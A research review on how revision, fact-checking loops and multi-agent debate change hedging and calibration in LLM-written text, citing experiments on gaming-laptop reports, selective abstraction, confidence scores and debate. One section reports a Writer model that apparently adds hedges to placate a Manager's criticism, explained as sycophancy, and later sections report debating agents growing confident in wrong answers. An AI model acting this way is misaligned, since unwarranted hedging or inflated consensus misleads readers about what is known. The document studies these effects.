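The researchers collected Amazon listings and customer reviews for 43 gaming laptops with the same graphics chip. For each laptop, a team of five agents wrote a report of about 1,000 words, covering the specifications, customer feedback, causes of complaints and recommendations. A Researcher retrieved the product data and reviews, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer produced the report and a Critic reviewed it. The Critic had a tool that compared claims with the stored source text and labelled each one verified, partly verified or unverified. A Manager passed the work from one agent to the next.

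Two versions of the team each reported on every laptop. In the flat team, the Manager could only comment on the latest piece of work, and the run ended after the Critic's review. In the hierarchical team, the Manager read everything the team had produced and could order an agent to redo its work, with specific instructions on what to fix. It could do this at most twice per report. An agent that ignored an order faced no penalty.

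Five models from different developers filled the roles at random: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3. For technical reasons, Qwen never served as Manager. For each laptop, both teams had the same model in any given role, so neither team had an advantage from a better Writer.

The flat team's Writer never revised, even when the Critic found fault with the report. The experiment therefore compares mandatory revision with no revision, and doesn't show what a Writer would do if it could choose whether to revise.

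### First and second drafts

The Manager sent work back in 32 of the 43 hierarchical runs, and in 31 of them the Writer produced a new draft. Agachan and colleagues recovered every draft from the logs and counted hedges using a fixed list of 69 words and phrases.

| Text | Number | Hedges per 1,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat team, only draft | 43 | 3.30 | 1,036 |
| Hierarchical team, first draft | 43 | 3.57 | 1,005 |
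| First draft, runs with a revision | 31 | 3.50 | 1,000 |
| Second draft, same runs | 31 | 5.45 | 1,038 |
| Hierarchical team, final report | 43 | 5.03 | 1,046 |

Before any revision, the two teams' reports were statistically indistinguishable in hedging, length and variety of vocabulary. The second draft had 1.95 more hedges per 1,000 words than the first, an increase too large and consistent to attribute to chance. The Writer changed little else. In the median case, 88% of the second draft's words appeared in the same order in the first draft. Even the most heavily revised draft kept about half of the earlier wording.

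The hierarchical team's final reports had 53% more hedges per 1,000 words than the flat team's, or about two more per report (6.0 against 3.9). Across all reports, "possible" rose from 12 uses to 31, "may" from 13 to 29 and "suggests" from 7 to 20, while "likely", the most common hedge, rose only from 38 to 43. Some reports changed much more than average. One had two hedges in its first draft, seven in its second and eight in its third.

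The Manager apparently sent back reports on laptops that are harder to write about with certainty, which is a problem when comparing revised and unrevised reports. For the 32 laptops where it intervened, even the flat team's reports averaged 3.74 hedges per 1,000 words, against 2.00 for the other 11. Comparing drafts from the same run avoids this problem because the laptop and the models stay the same.

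The Manager may also have sent back unusually assertive drafts, which might have become more hedged on any second attempt. There is little sign of this in the averages. The first drafts that the Writer later revised averaged 3.50 hedges per 1,000 words, close to the flat team's 3.74 for almost the same laptops. But the comparison can't show how revision would have changed the drafts that the Manager accepted.

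### Quality, accuracy and cost

The same five models also scored every report from 1 to 5. The flat team scored slightly higher on utility (4.72 against 4.62) and writing clarity (4.45 against 4.36). The difference in clarity came mainly from conciseness, although the reports were equally long. Of the three scores that make up utility, only "strategic depth" differed significantly between the teams. It measures whether a report connects product flaws to business consequences such as returns and reputation.

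Agachan and colleagues infer that the judges marked the hierarchical reports down for hedging and padding, but don't report whether the more heavily hedged reports scored lower.

The judges agreed poorly on scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for utility. Some of this disagreement doesn't affect a paired comparison, since a harsh judge scores both reports low. All five judges favoured the flat team on utility, and that result holds whichever judge is left out. The clarity result is weaker, because GPT-5.4 leaned towards the hierarchical team and leaving out any one of three other judges makes the difference statistically insignificant.

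Two people then compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. Excluding one tie, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, close to an even split. One preferred it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19. So there is no good evidence that human readers would find the revised reports worse.

Lower scores from AI judges also would not show that the hedges were unwarranted. The judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* marked down correct answers just for expressing uncertainty, while the AI reviewers in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* rewarded qualifications that were mostly redundant.

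Revision made no difference to the accuracy of the product specifications. The researchers' first measure marked some correct specifications as errors, for example because it counted graphics memory as main memory. A stricter recount covered five to seven specifications per laptop, such as the processor, storage and price, and 85 of the 86 reports had all of them right. The one error was in a hierarchical report. The Manager had almost no specification errors to correct, so the experiment can't show whether a manager helps when drafts contain many.

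Nobody checked the reports' other claims, such as why customers complained about a part. Most of the hedges probably apply to claims like these, since there is little reason to hedge a listed price or processor. Without knowing how often such claims are true, we can't tell whether the extra hedges improved or worsened the reports' calibration.

The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer than the flat team. In the 11 runs where the Manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical team's reports scored slightly higher than the flat team's, though 11 pairs are too few to tell the difference from chance. Within the hierarchical team, each additional loop was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. The drop shrinks to 0.07 points without the three runs in which the Manager requested a third loop and hit the cap. Revision may not have caused the drop, since weak drafts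 are more likely to be sent back.

### Why the Writer hedged more

Agachan and colleagues explain the hedging as sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to go along with whoever corrects them. On this account, the Manager demands a change but can't point to a checkable error. The Writer has nothing definite to fix, so it complies by making its claims more tentative. The small edits fit this account, because a Writer that had reconsidered its analysis would probably have changed more of the text.

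The account assumes that the orders didn't identify real faults, but the researchers don't report what the orders said. In all 31 runs, the second draft came after a review by the Critic, and the Manager had instructions to send work back if the Critic had found major errors. Some orders may have relayed claims that the Critic's tool had labelled unverified. If the Writer had stated that poor cooling causes a laptop's crashes, and the Critic found no support for this in the reviews, changing "causes" to "may cause" would be reasonable. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that the word list counts such a hedge in the same way as an evasive one.

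Even if the hedges were unwarranted, the Manager's authority may not have caused them. The experiment didn't test whether Writers would hedge as much if they received the same criticism as a suggestion. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asking a model to make a paragraph scientifically accurate was enough to produce ungrounded qualifications, even without a manager. Chang eliminated nearly all defensive statements by filtering the objections before the writer saw them. Both results suggest that models become more cautious when asked to check claims or shown objections, whoever is asking.

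In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 agents different kinds of authority in 12-turn discussions that evaluated text. Agents with authority based on expertise or personal standing influenced the others more than agents with only a formal position. This is weak evidence about a manager agent that orders revisions, because the task was different, but it gives no reason to think that formal rank has a special effect.

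A second pass probably doesn't add hedges by itself, since GPT and Claude models added almost no qualifications when they polished paragraphs for three rounds in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. The best-supported explanation is that the Writer hedged more in response to criticism. To find out whether authority increases hedging further, researchers could give the same Critic's review to two Writers, order one to revise and let the other decide whether to. They would also need to check each newly hedged claim against the customer reviews.

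### Revising only after a failed check

Agachan and colleagues propose that a report be sent back for revision when it fails a specific check, such as having a missing section or a claim that fails verification, and not because a manager judges that it could be better. They did not test this rule. The Manager decided on every loop in their experiment, and they list a comparison of the two triggers as future work. For short reports like these, they recommend the flat team as the default.

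The rule depends on the quality of the check, and the verification tool in this experiment is a doubtful choice. It converts a claim and the stored text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scores their similarity as 1 ÷ (1 + distance). A claim counts as verified if it scores at least 0.7 and unverified if it scores below 0.5, thresholds the researchers set by inspecting some examples. But similar text can contradict a claim, as in "the fan is loud" and "the fan is not loud", and a sound conclusion drawn from twenty reviews may not closely resemble any of them. If this tool triggered revision, it could send back well-supported claims and accept false ones.

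The nearest test of selective revision comes from questions about company finances. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, start from the observation that revision can repair some faults and damage content that was already right. Let m be the share of the required content that is missing or wrong in the draft, f the share of those faults that revision repairs, and d the share of correct content that it damages. The expected gain is

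gain = m × f − (1 − m) × d

and revision breaks even when m = d ÷ (f + d). With three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, an ordinary instruction to check and revise repaired 8.1% of the faults and damaged 6.7% of the correct content. At those rates, revision pays only if at least 45% of the required content is missing or wrong. For the laptop specifications, m was close to zero, so revising them could hardly have helped.

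Guo and colleagues built a system that estimates how much of a draft is wrong and revises only if the estimate is above the break-even point. It then points the model to the suspect passage and limits what it may change. The system repaired 14.6% of the faults and damaged 2.1% of the correct content. To test whether choosing when to revise helped, they also ran a version that revised every draft. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 35.6% to 30.4%, a difference of seven questions out of 135. On a larger benchmark with another model, it fell by 2.4 points. Removing the limits on editing lowered accuracy more, by 8.2 and 4.0 points respectively.

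These results support revising selectively, but they don't test the proposed rule directly. The system relies on an estimate learned from questions with known answers, which a team writing open-ended reports wouldn't have. Guo and colleagues also didn't measure hedging.

Pointing out a specific fault doesn't guarantee a careful revision either. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. When the feedback identified one missing point, the agents added it more than 90% of the time but weakened or lost about 31% of the points they had already covered. When told only to reflect on the report and revise it, they weakened or lost about 13%, though one agent then returned a report without any citations 68% of the time.

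Chen and colleagues had a separate model make the revisions for two of the agents, which reduced the damage from specific feedback to about 10%. This suggests that a failed check should also limit what the writer may change. To protect calibration, the writer could soften the claim that failed but not the claims around it. Chang's instruction not to weaken claims unrelated to the criticism is a simple version of this limit.

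## Fact-checking and revision that marks uncertainty

A fact-checking loop limits each edit to the claim that failed a check. It splits a draft into short claims, searches for evidence on each, and corrects, deletes, softens or keeps the claim. Usually, a last step joins the surviving claims into readable prose. One sentence can contain several claims of very different certainty, so this procedure could in principle give each claim its own degree of doubt. But most developers designed their systems to remove errors, and any change to the draft's hedges is a side effect.

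### Checking against sources or fresh questions

Two early methods set the pattern. RARR, by Gao and colleagues, searches for evidence on the claims in a draft and edits those the evidence doesn't support, while trying to preserve the writer's meaning. Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, relies on the model's own knowledge. The model writes questions about the facts in its draft, answers them separately so that the draft's wording influences the answers less, and revises the draft to match.

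RARR's main strength is preserving a draft's intent, judging by the results that Huang (2026) reviews in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Gao and colleagues gave RARR and a specially trained editor, EFEC, the same drafts and evidence. On 150 passages answering factual questions, human ratings of how well the evidence supported the text rose by 12.9 points with EFEC and 8.0 points with RARR. But EFEC fully preserved the intent of only 16% of the drafts, compared with 90% for RARR. Hedging wasn't measured separately, so we can't tell from these results how often either editor kept a word like "probably".

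Chain-of-Verification has a different weakness, which Huang also points out. The model answers the verification questions from the same memory it used to write the draft, so if it has learned a wrong date, it can repeat the error and appear to confirm it.

### One hedged sentence, four edits

Suppose a draft about a small-town bridge contains the sentence "The bridge was probably completed in March 1931." The checker finds a single relevant page, an undated tourist leaflet that gives May 1931.

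| Choice | Revised text | What happens to the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The bridge was completed in May 1931. | The hedge disappears, although the only evidence is a leaflet |
| Delete | (nothing) | The reader can't tell that the date was in doubt |
| Soften | The bridge was completed in 1931. | The plain wording covers only what the draft and the leaflet agree on |
| Keep | The bridge was probably completed in March 1931. | The hedge survives, but the conflicting date goes unmentioned |

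On this evidence, the broader claim is the best of the four, though a sentence giving both dates would tell the reader more. The writer could also change "probably" to "possibly", which keeps the month but expresses more doubt about it. If the checker had found the builder's own records, the flat correction would be right.

Correcting a draft to match a source can introduce errors, because a claim can be supported by a source and still be false. Huang gives the example of a page that names the previous holder of an office. An editor that copies the name into a text about the current holder makes the text better supported but wrong. If the draft had given the right name with a hedge, the edit would replace it with the wrong name, stated confidently.

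Deleting claims makes the remaining text look more reliable than the writer's knowledge is. If a draft has 20 claims, five of them false, and a checker deletes three false claims and five true ones, the error rate falls from 25% to 17%. But the reader has lost five true statements and has no sign that anything is missing. Conformal factuality, a method that Huang describes, deletes the least reliable claims, using examples with known answers to decide how many to delete to keep errors below a chosen limit. Its guarantee holds on average over similar questions, not for any single answer, and it doesn't ensure that the remaining text is informative.

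The checker may also find nothing. For an obscure bridge, this is weak evidence against the date, because many true facts about small towns don't appear on the pages the checker searches. An empty search should lower confidence more if the checker usually finds support for true claims. A loop that treats every empty search as a refutation will delete true claims about obscure subjects far more often than true claims about famous ones.

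### Replacing a doubtful detail with a broader claim

In 2023, Google's Bard chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. Without the words "very first", the statement would have been true. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this example to introduce selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful detail with a broader claim to which the model assigns higher confidence.

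The model writes an answer, splits it into single facts and states its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For every fact below a chosen threshold, it writes a sequence of broader versions, such as "born in Warsaw, Poland", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe". Each version must follow from the one before, and the last step is to leave the fact out. The model then rates its confidence in each version, and the system picks the most specific one above the threshold:

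chosen version = a_j with the smallest j for which confidence(a_j) > θ

Here a₀ is the original fact, larger values of j denote broader versions, and θ is the threshold. Finally, the model writes a new text from the chosen versions. Goren and colleagues checked 582 of the broadening steps by hand and found 96.2% valid. The confidence scores are not fully independent, because the prompt told the model to rate a broader version at least as high as the original.

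The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, a benchmark that calls for long, detailed answers on many subjects. They measured risk as the share of claims for which an automated checker found no support in Wikipedia. To measure how much information a claim carries, they estimated how far it narrows down the possible subjects:

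information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of entities of that type)

The knowledge base Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

Raising the threshold lowers the risk but also removes information. Goren and colleagues plotted risk against information and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. Selective abstraction did better than deletion for all five models on both sets of questions, reducing the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for LongFact. Another method let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without the sequence of broader versions. Compared with this method, selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of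 only 7% for biographies and 8% for LongFact, and gpt-oss-120b did slightly better with free rewriting on biographies. The advantage over deletion therefore seems to come mostly from rewriting doubtful claims one at a time, and less from the sequence of broader versions.

Methods that rework the whole answer left a larger share of unsupported claims than selective abstraction did at the same level of information. The table gives the difference for each method, averaged over the five models.

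| Method | Biographies, percentage points | LongFact, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-revision, one pass | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| Self-revision, two passes | 20.2 | 17.7 |
| Self-revision, four passes | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| Instruction to be only as specific as the model is sure | 12.0 | 9.6 |

In self-revision, the model received its full answer with an instruction to remove uncertain claims or make them less specific. Selective abstraction uses almost the same instruction and differs mainly in handling claims separately and applying an explicit threshold. A second pass of self-revision widened the gap between the two methods. The averages don't show whether the extra pass removed true details or added new claims, and Goren and colleagues note that some of the methods they compared produced answers with more information than the original. Chain-of-Verification's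 results varied greatly between models, trailing by between 0.8 points for gpt-oss-120b on biographies and 39.6 points for GPT-5.2 on LongFact.

The measure of risk probably favours broad claims somewhat. The checker labels a claim "unsupported" both when Wikipedia contradicts it and when it finds no evidence either way. Wikipedia is more likely to contain support for "born in Poland" than for a street address in Warsaw, even if both are true. Some of the fall in risk may therefore come from claims being easier to verify rather than more often true.

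How much information the method loses depends on the threshold and on the model's knowledge of the subject. In one example, 26% of the claims in gpt-oss-120b's description of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak were unsupported. A threshold of 90 cut this to 14% and kept 83% of the information, while a threshold of 98 cut it to 6% and kept 47%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had much less knowledge of the film director George Cukor. At a threshold of 98, its biography of him kept 18% of the information and included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." In tests of usefulness, human and AI judges generally preferred the abstracted answers to the originals, though the strength of this preference varied with the model.

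Selective abstraction states the broader claim plainly, without marking doubt, and the instructions for splitting the draft into facts contain no rule about keeping hedges. A reader of "Cukor was born in the 1890s" can't tell whether the model had low confidence in the year or simply omitted it. Readers tend to take a plain statement as nearly certain, so calibration can still improve if more of the plain statements are supported. In the Marburg example, the supported share rose from 74% to 94%. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers where the system has made a claim broader.

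The method also fails when the model is confidently wrong. Qwen3-4B wrote that the Oakland Raiders chose Darrius Heyward-Bey 14th in the 2009 NFL draft. He was the seventh pick, but the error remained even at a threshold of 99. Comparing stated confidence with known answers can show how high the threshold needs to be for a given model. Goren and colleagues did this with 30% of the questions in each set to find the lowest threshold that would keep risk near a chosen target. On the remaining questions, the average risk was close to the target.

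### Printing a score beside each claim

A system can show the reader how confident it is instead of making doubtful claims broader. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about a question, list the claims it could make and give each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system drops claims that score below 0.8 and turns the rest into an answer, with the score printed after each claim.

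The model generates the confidence scores itself, but training taught it how they relate to evidence. An automated fact-checker compared the model's claims with retrieved sources. A larger Llama model then rewrote the scores while leaving the claims unchanged, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer the corrected version. The correction instructions assign scores above 0.8 to supported claims, about 0.5 to inconclusive ones and near 0 to unsupported ones, so an empty search is not treated as a refutation.

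Liu and Wang found that they had to train confidence and accuracy separately. When one reward covered both, the model learned to make more correct claims, but about 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. They therefore trained confidence first, then trained accuracy without rewarding or penalizing the parts of the text that expressed confidence.

Training improved calibration on FactBench but worsened it on biographies. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce errors, 84.4% of the trained model's claims were correct, against 77.1% for L2RF, an earlier training method that rewards accuracy but not calibration. Compared with the original model, ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, training raised accuracy from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang attribute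 the original model's good calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence, but that can't explain why it also separated right claims from wrong ones slightly better. Comparisons between the original and trained models are inexact because Liu and Wang took the original model's confidence from token probabilities and the trained model's from its stated scores.

These figures describe the list of claims, not the finished answer. A final rewriting step can strengthen a claim's wording, as the paraphrasing experiments showed, without changing the number beside it. Dropping claims raises the same problem as deletion, because the reader never learns that the model considered a date and gave it a confidence of 0.3. The example Liu and Wang used to teach the format suggests a way to preserve more information. It assigns a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators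 at a Chicago factory in 1886, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. The final answer omits the exact number but still reports the deaths.

### Choosing hedges to match an estimate

Verbal hedges are harder to control than printed numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a method that estimates how likely an answer is to be right, corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, and rewrites the answer with hedges that convey the corrected figure. The researchers tried three sources for the estimate: how certain the draft's wording sounds, as rated by three small language models; the token probabilities; and how many of 20 sampled answers share the same meaning.

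The correction fits a curve to the first 30% of each benchmark:

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(confidence) + b)

The logit function converts a probability to log-odds, σ converts log-odds back to a probability, and w and b are the values that best predict which answers are right. The system then looks up the five hedges whose perceived confidence is closest to the corrected estimate, and another model works suitable ones into the answer.

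The table shows each step's effect, averaged over five open models and three question sets. The error is a version of ECE that allows for readers interpreting the same words differently.

| Source of the estimate | Error of the estimate, uncorrected | Error of the estimate, corrected | Error of the rewritten wording | AUROC of the rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft's wording | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
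| Token probabilities | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The drafts' own wording had an error of about 0.30, which all three versions halved or nearly halved. Asking the models to hedge when unsure lowered it only to 0.28. But rewriting also lost some of the accuracy of the corrected estimates. When the estimates were based on agreement among answers, the error was 0.06 for the numbers and 0.15 for the wording. Rewriting largely preserved the ranking of the estimates, with a correlation above 0.9 between the numbers and the perceived certainty of the text. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from hedges that sound consistently stronger or weaker than intended.

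The last column shows why the source of the estimate matters. The drafts' wording had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, and rewriting based on that wording left it at 0.54. The text became less overconfident overall, but readers were no better able to tell which answers to doubt, much as when every confidence is set to the average accuracy. Agreement among 20 answers was more informative, and some of that information carried over into the rewritten text, but an AUROC of 0.63 is still weak discrimination.

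The correction also needs questions with known answers. With agreement as the source, a curve fitted on one question set still lowered the error on the others by 30% to 62%, which is encouraging for use on new subjects. All these results depend on one panel of three models that both rated the hedges in the lookup list and graded the rewritten answers, which gives the system an advantage. The panel is still a reasonable stand-in for readers, because its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on a separate set of sentences.

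### Hedges that match the model's own uncertainty

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead wanted a model's stated confidence to match how consistently it gives the same answer, whether or not the answer is true. To measure consistency, they sampled 20 more answers to a question and had another model judge whether each agreed with a given sentence. Consistency ranges from 0, when all 20 contradict the sentence, to 1, when all 20 support it.

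The training rewards a model for attaching a score to each sentence that is close to this consistency. It also rewards correct answers, and scores that match correctness, though with less weight. The new element is a self-assessment. After each response, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores are close to its measured consistency, and the training compares that prediction with the actual share:

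Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Responses with better-than-average confidence scores then get 1 + Z times the weight in training. A model that reports its confidence well and correctly identifies when it does so therefore gets up to twice the reinforcement.

An editing pass converts the scores into hedges. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the response and a list of suitable hedges for each sentence, with instructions to remove any existing hedges, insert new ones from the list and leave the facts unchanged. Liu and colleagues also describe a version with a second editing pass, whose instructions include the rule "Do not change the confidence level of any claim." The results below are for the single pass. A faithfulness score of 1 means that expressed confidence always matches consistency, and constant confidence would score 0.5.

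| Model | Before training | After training, numerical scores | After editing, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The editing pass barely changed the average score, but it moved scores on individual benchmarks by up to 0.06 in both directions, so the stable average partly reflects gains and losses that cancel out. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both chose the hedges and judged how confident the edited sentences sounded, so other readers might find a larger mismatch. Still, the editing pass did far less damage than ordinary paraphrasing, probably because the editor had an explicit confidence level for each sentence and didn't have to infer one from the draft.

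Hedges that faithfully express a model's uncertainty are useful only to the extent that this uncertainty tracks whether its answers are true. Liu and colleagues measured how well the models' consistency predicted correctness using the Brier score, where lower is better. After training, Llama answered 41% of the questions correctly and scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 0.41. Qwen scored 0.19, better than the score of about 0.25 for such a constant guess. Llama's edited text thus reflects its consistency accurately, but that consistency is a poor guide to whether its answers are true.

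## Debate among several models

In a debate, every model both writes and critiques answers. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and reasons and revises its own. After a set number of rounds, or once they all agree, the system counts votes or has another model choose the final answer. Developers hope the models will catch mistakes that a lone model would miss.

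A group of models can show uncertainty through each model's stated confidence and through disagreement between models. Debate can change both. A model may become more confident because others agree with it, and when a dissenter gives in, the vote no longer shows that anyone had doubts.

### Debating compared with revising alone

A model in a debate reconsiders the question and also reads its peers' comments, so a fair test has to separate the effects of the two. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with teams of ten copies of a small open model. Each copy answered a question, gave a confidence from 0 to 100 and revised its answer twice. The team then voted. In the debates, each copy saw the answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each copy got the same instruction to revise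 but saw only its own previous answer.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and from five difficult exam subjects in MMLU, such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 mathematics problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. The researchers ran each test three times. In the table, agreement is the average share of copies that gave the team's most common answer. The confidence gap is the average confidence of copies with a right answer minus that of copies with a wrong one.

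| Model and test | Team accuracy, debate | Team accuracy, alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone | Confidence gap, debate | Confidence gap, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% | 7.4 | 9.3 |
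| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, exams | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Debate was less accurate than self-correction in all six cases, although neither difference for Llama was statistically significant. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens.

The most extreme miscalibration occurred when copies of Ministral debated mathematics problems. Their average confidence was 98.1, but only 14.4% of their individual answers were right. After self-correction, average confidence was 97.9 and 37.3% of the answers were right. Debate therefore lowered accuracy without raising stated confidence, which was near the maximum in both cases. The copies also didn't converge on a shared wrong answer, since they agreed less after debating than after working alone.

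Stated confidence had little room to rise in this experiment because between 78.5% and 95.6% of the scores, depending on the model, were already 100 before debate. After debate, the scores were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The confidence gap shrank in all six cases, and for Ministral on exam questions it fell to half a point.

Reading a lot of confident reasoning on any subject may be enough to narrow the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, even without peers' arguments about the problem itself. In a third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, and the gap was again smaller than after self-correction in all six cases.

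Debate inflated certainty more clearly when confidence was measured as the share of copies that voted for the winning answer. This share exceeded the team's accuracy by 5.5 to 18.8 percentage points after self-correction and by 21.5 to 34.6 points after debate, and the excess grew in every case. A user who saw nine of ten copies agree would therefore have more reason for doubt if the copies had debated.

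Results for other models, from smaller follow-up tests, were mixed. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, reached 96.5% agreement on the mathematics problems but was right less often after debate than after self-correction (58.6% against 63.0%). Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly better with debate on exam questions (90% against 87%) and slightly worse on mathematics. Current models resemble Qwen3-8B more than they resemble the three models in the table, so the main results may overstate how much accuracy a modern system would lose.

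### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

When two copies of one model give the same answer to a difficult question, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same agreement between two people who have never met, which is a good reason to trust the answer. The copies have learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, give a formula for combining the confidences c₁ and c₂ of two models that agree, if their errors are independent:

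combined confidence = c₁c₂ ÷ (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If two models independently reach the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and each is 70% sure, their agreement justifies a confidence of 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. But if the second model always repeats the first, they agree on every question and are still right only 70% of the time.

Real models fall in between. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat. The copies took the roles of a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and each decided whether a set of evidence supported a claim. Over six datasets, the correlation was 0.52 between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's, and 0.86 between the advocate's and the expert's. The table applies these correlations to two models that are each right 70% of the time.

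| Correlation between the two models' errors | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 84% |
| 0.52 (like the sceptic and the advocate) | 80% | 75% |
| 0.86 (like the advocate and the expert) | 94% | 71% |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 70% |

With a correlation of 0.86, the models agree on nearly everything, and their agreement raises the chance of a right answer by only one percentage point. A model that treats its copy's agreement as independent confirmation would raise its confidence by 14 points. The error would be far larger if nine copies agreed.

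Different role descriptions therefore provide less independence than they seem to. Ji also tried seven rewritten sets of role instructions, and 49 of 120 test claims remained wrong under all eight sets, including the original. Models become more dependent on each other when they read each other's answers, even if they started with different mistakes.

One remedy is to discount agreement. Elahi and colleagues convert each confidence to log-odds, add them up and multiply the sum by a number w between 0 and 1:

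combined confidence = σ(w × (logit(c₁) + logit(c₂)))

When w is 1, the formula is the same as the one for independent models. When w is one half, two models that are each 70% confident have a combined confidence of 70%, which is right if they are perfect copies. The researchers chose w using questions with known answers and tested the method on 30 pairs of open models that exchanged reasoning once. The discount improved both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. It didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, because using the same w throughout doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

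Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing different models, the more obvious remedy, can help or hurt. After debating, a team of five Llama and five Ministral copies got 62.0% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% for the single-model teams. On exam questions, the mixed team got 48.0%, compared with Ministral's 62.0%. The mixed team's figures are less certain because they come from a single run on 100 questions per test, while the other teams' figures are averages over three runs.

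### Confidence in groups that end up wrong

The confidence scores in those experiments started too high to rise much. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups with more room for change. They ran 7,300 tasks, including questions on medicine, finance and ethics, usually with three, five or seven agents built on open models. In most tasks that didn't involve code, the agents answered independently, then saw each other's answers, confidence scores and explanations for up to four more rounds.

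| Average confidence, in points out of 100 | Runs that ended wrong | Runs that ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from first to last round | 10.49 | 5.54 |
| Rise after an agent switched answers | 7.42 | 10.56 |
| Level in the last round | 89.34 | 93.10 |

Confidence rose almost twice as much in the runs that ended wrong as in those that ended right. Subtracting the rises from the final levels gives starting levels of about 79 for the wrong runs and 88 for the right ones. Lower confidence therefore became a weaker warning of a wrong answer, as the gap shrank during debate from about nine points to four.

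Switching answers also made agents more confident. The increase was larger in runs that ended with the right answer, which suggests that some of it followed real corrections. But confidence also rose after switches in runs that ended with a wrong one, where many agents had presumably switched to a wrong answer.

Debate length may explain some of the difference between right and wrong runs. Confidence can't change in a debate that ends after one round, and 39% of the right runs ended that way, compared with 11% of the wrong ones. If the averages include these runs, the rises in the longer debates were closer together, at about 9 and 12 points. The study also had no condition in which agents revised alone, so it doesn't show that the other agents caused the rise. Qwen grew more confident during repeated self-critique without any peers.

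Some increase in confidence was justified, because the answers improved. The majority answer was right in about 39% of runs after the first round, and the final answer was right in about 56%. Part of this gain is probably because agents sometimes gave no usable answer in the first round. However, confidence grew most in the runs where it should have fallen.

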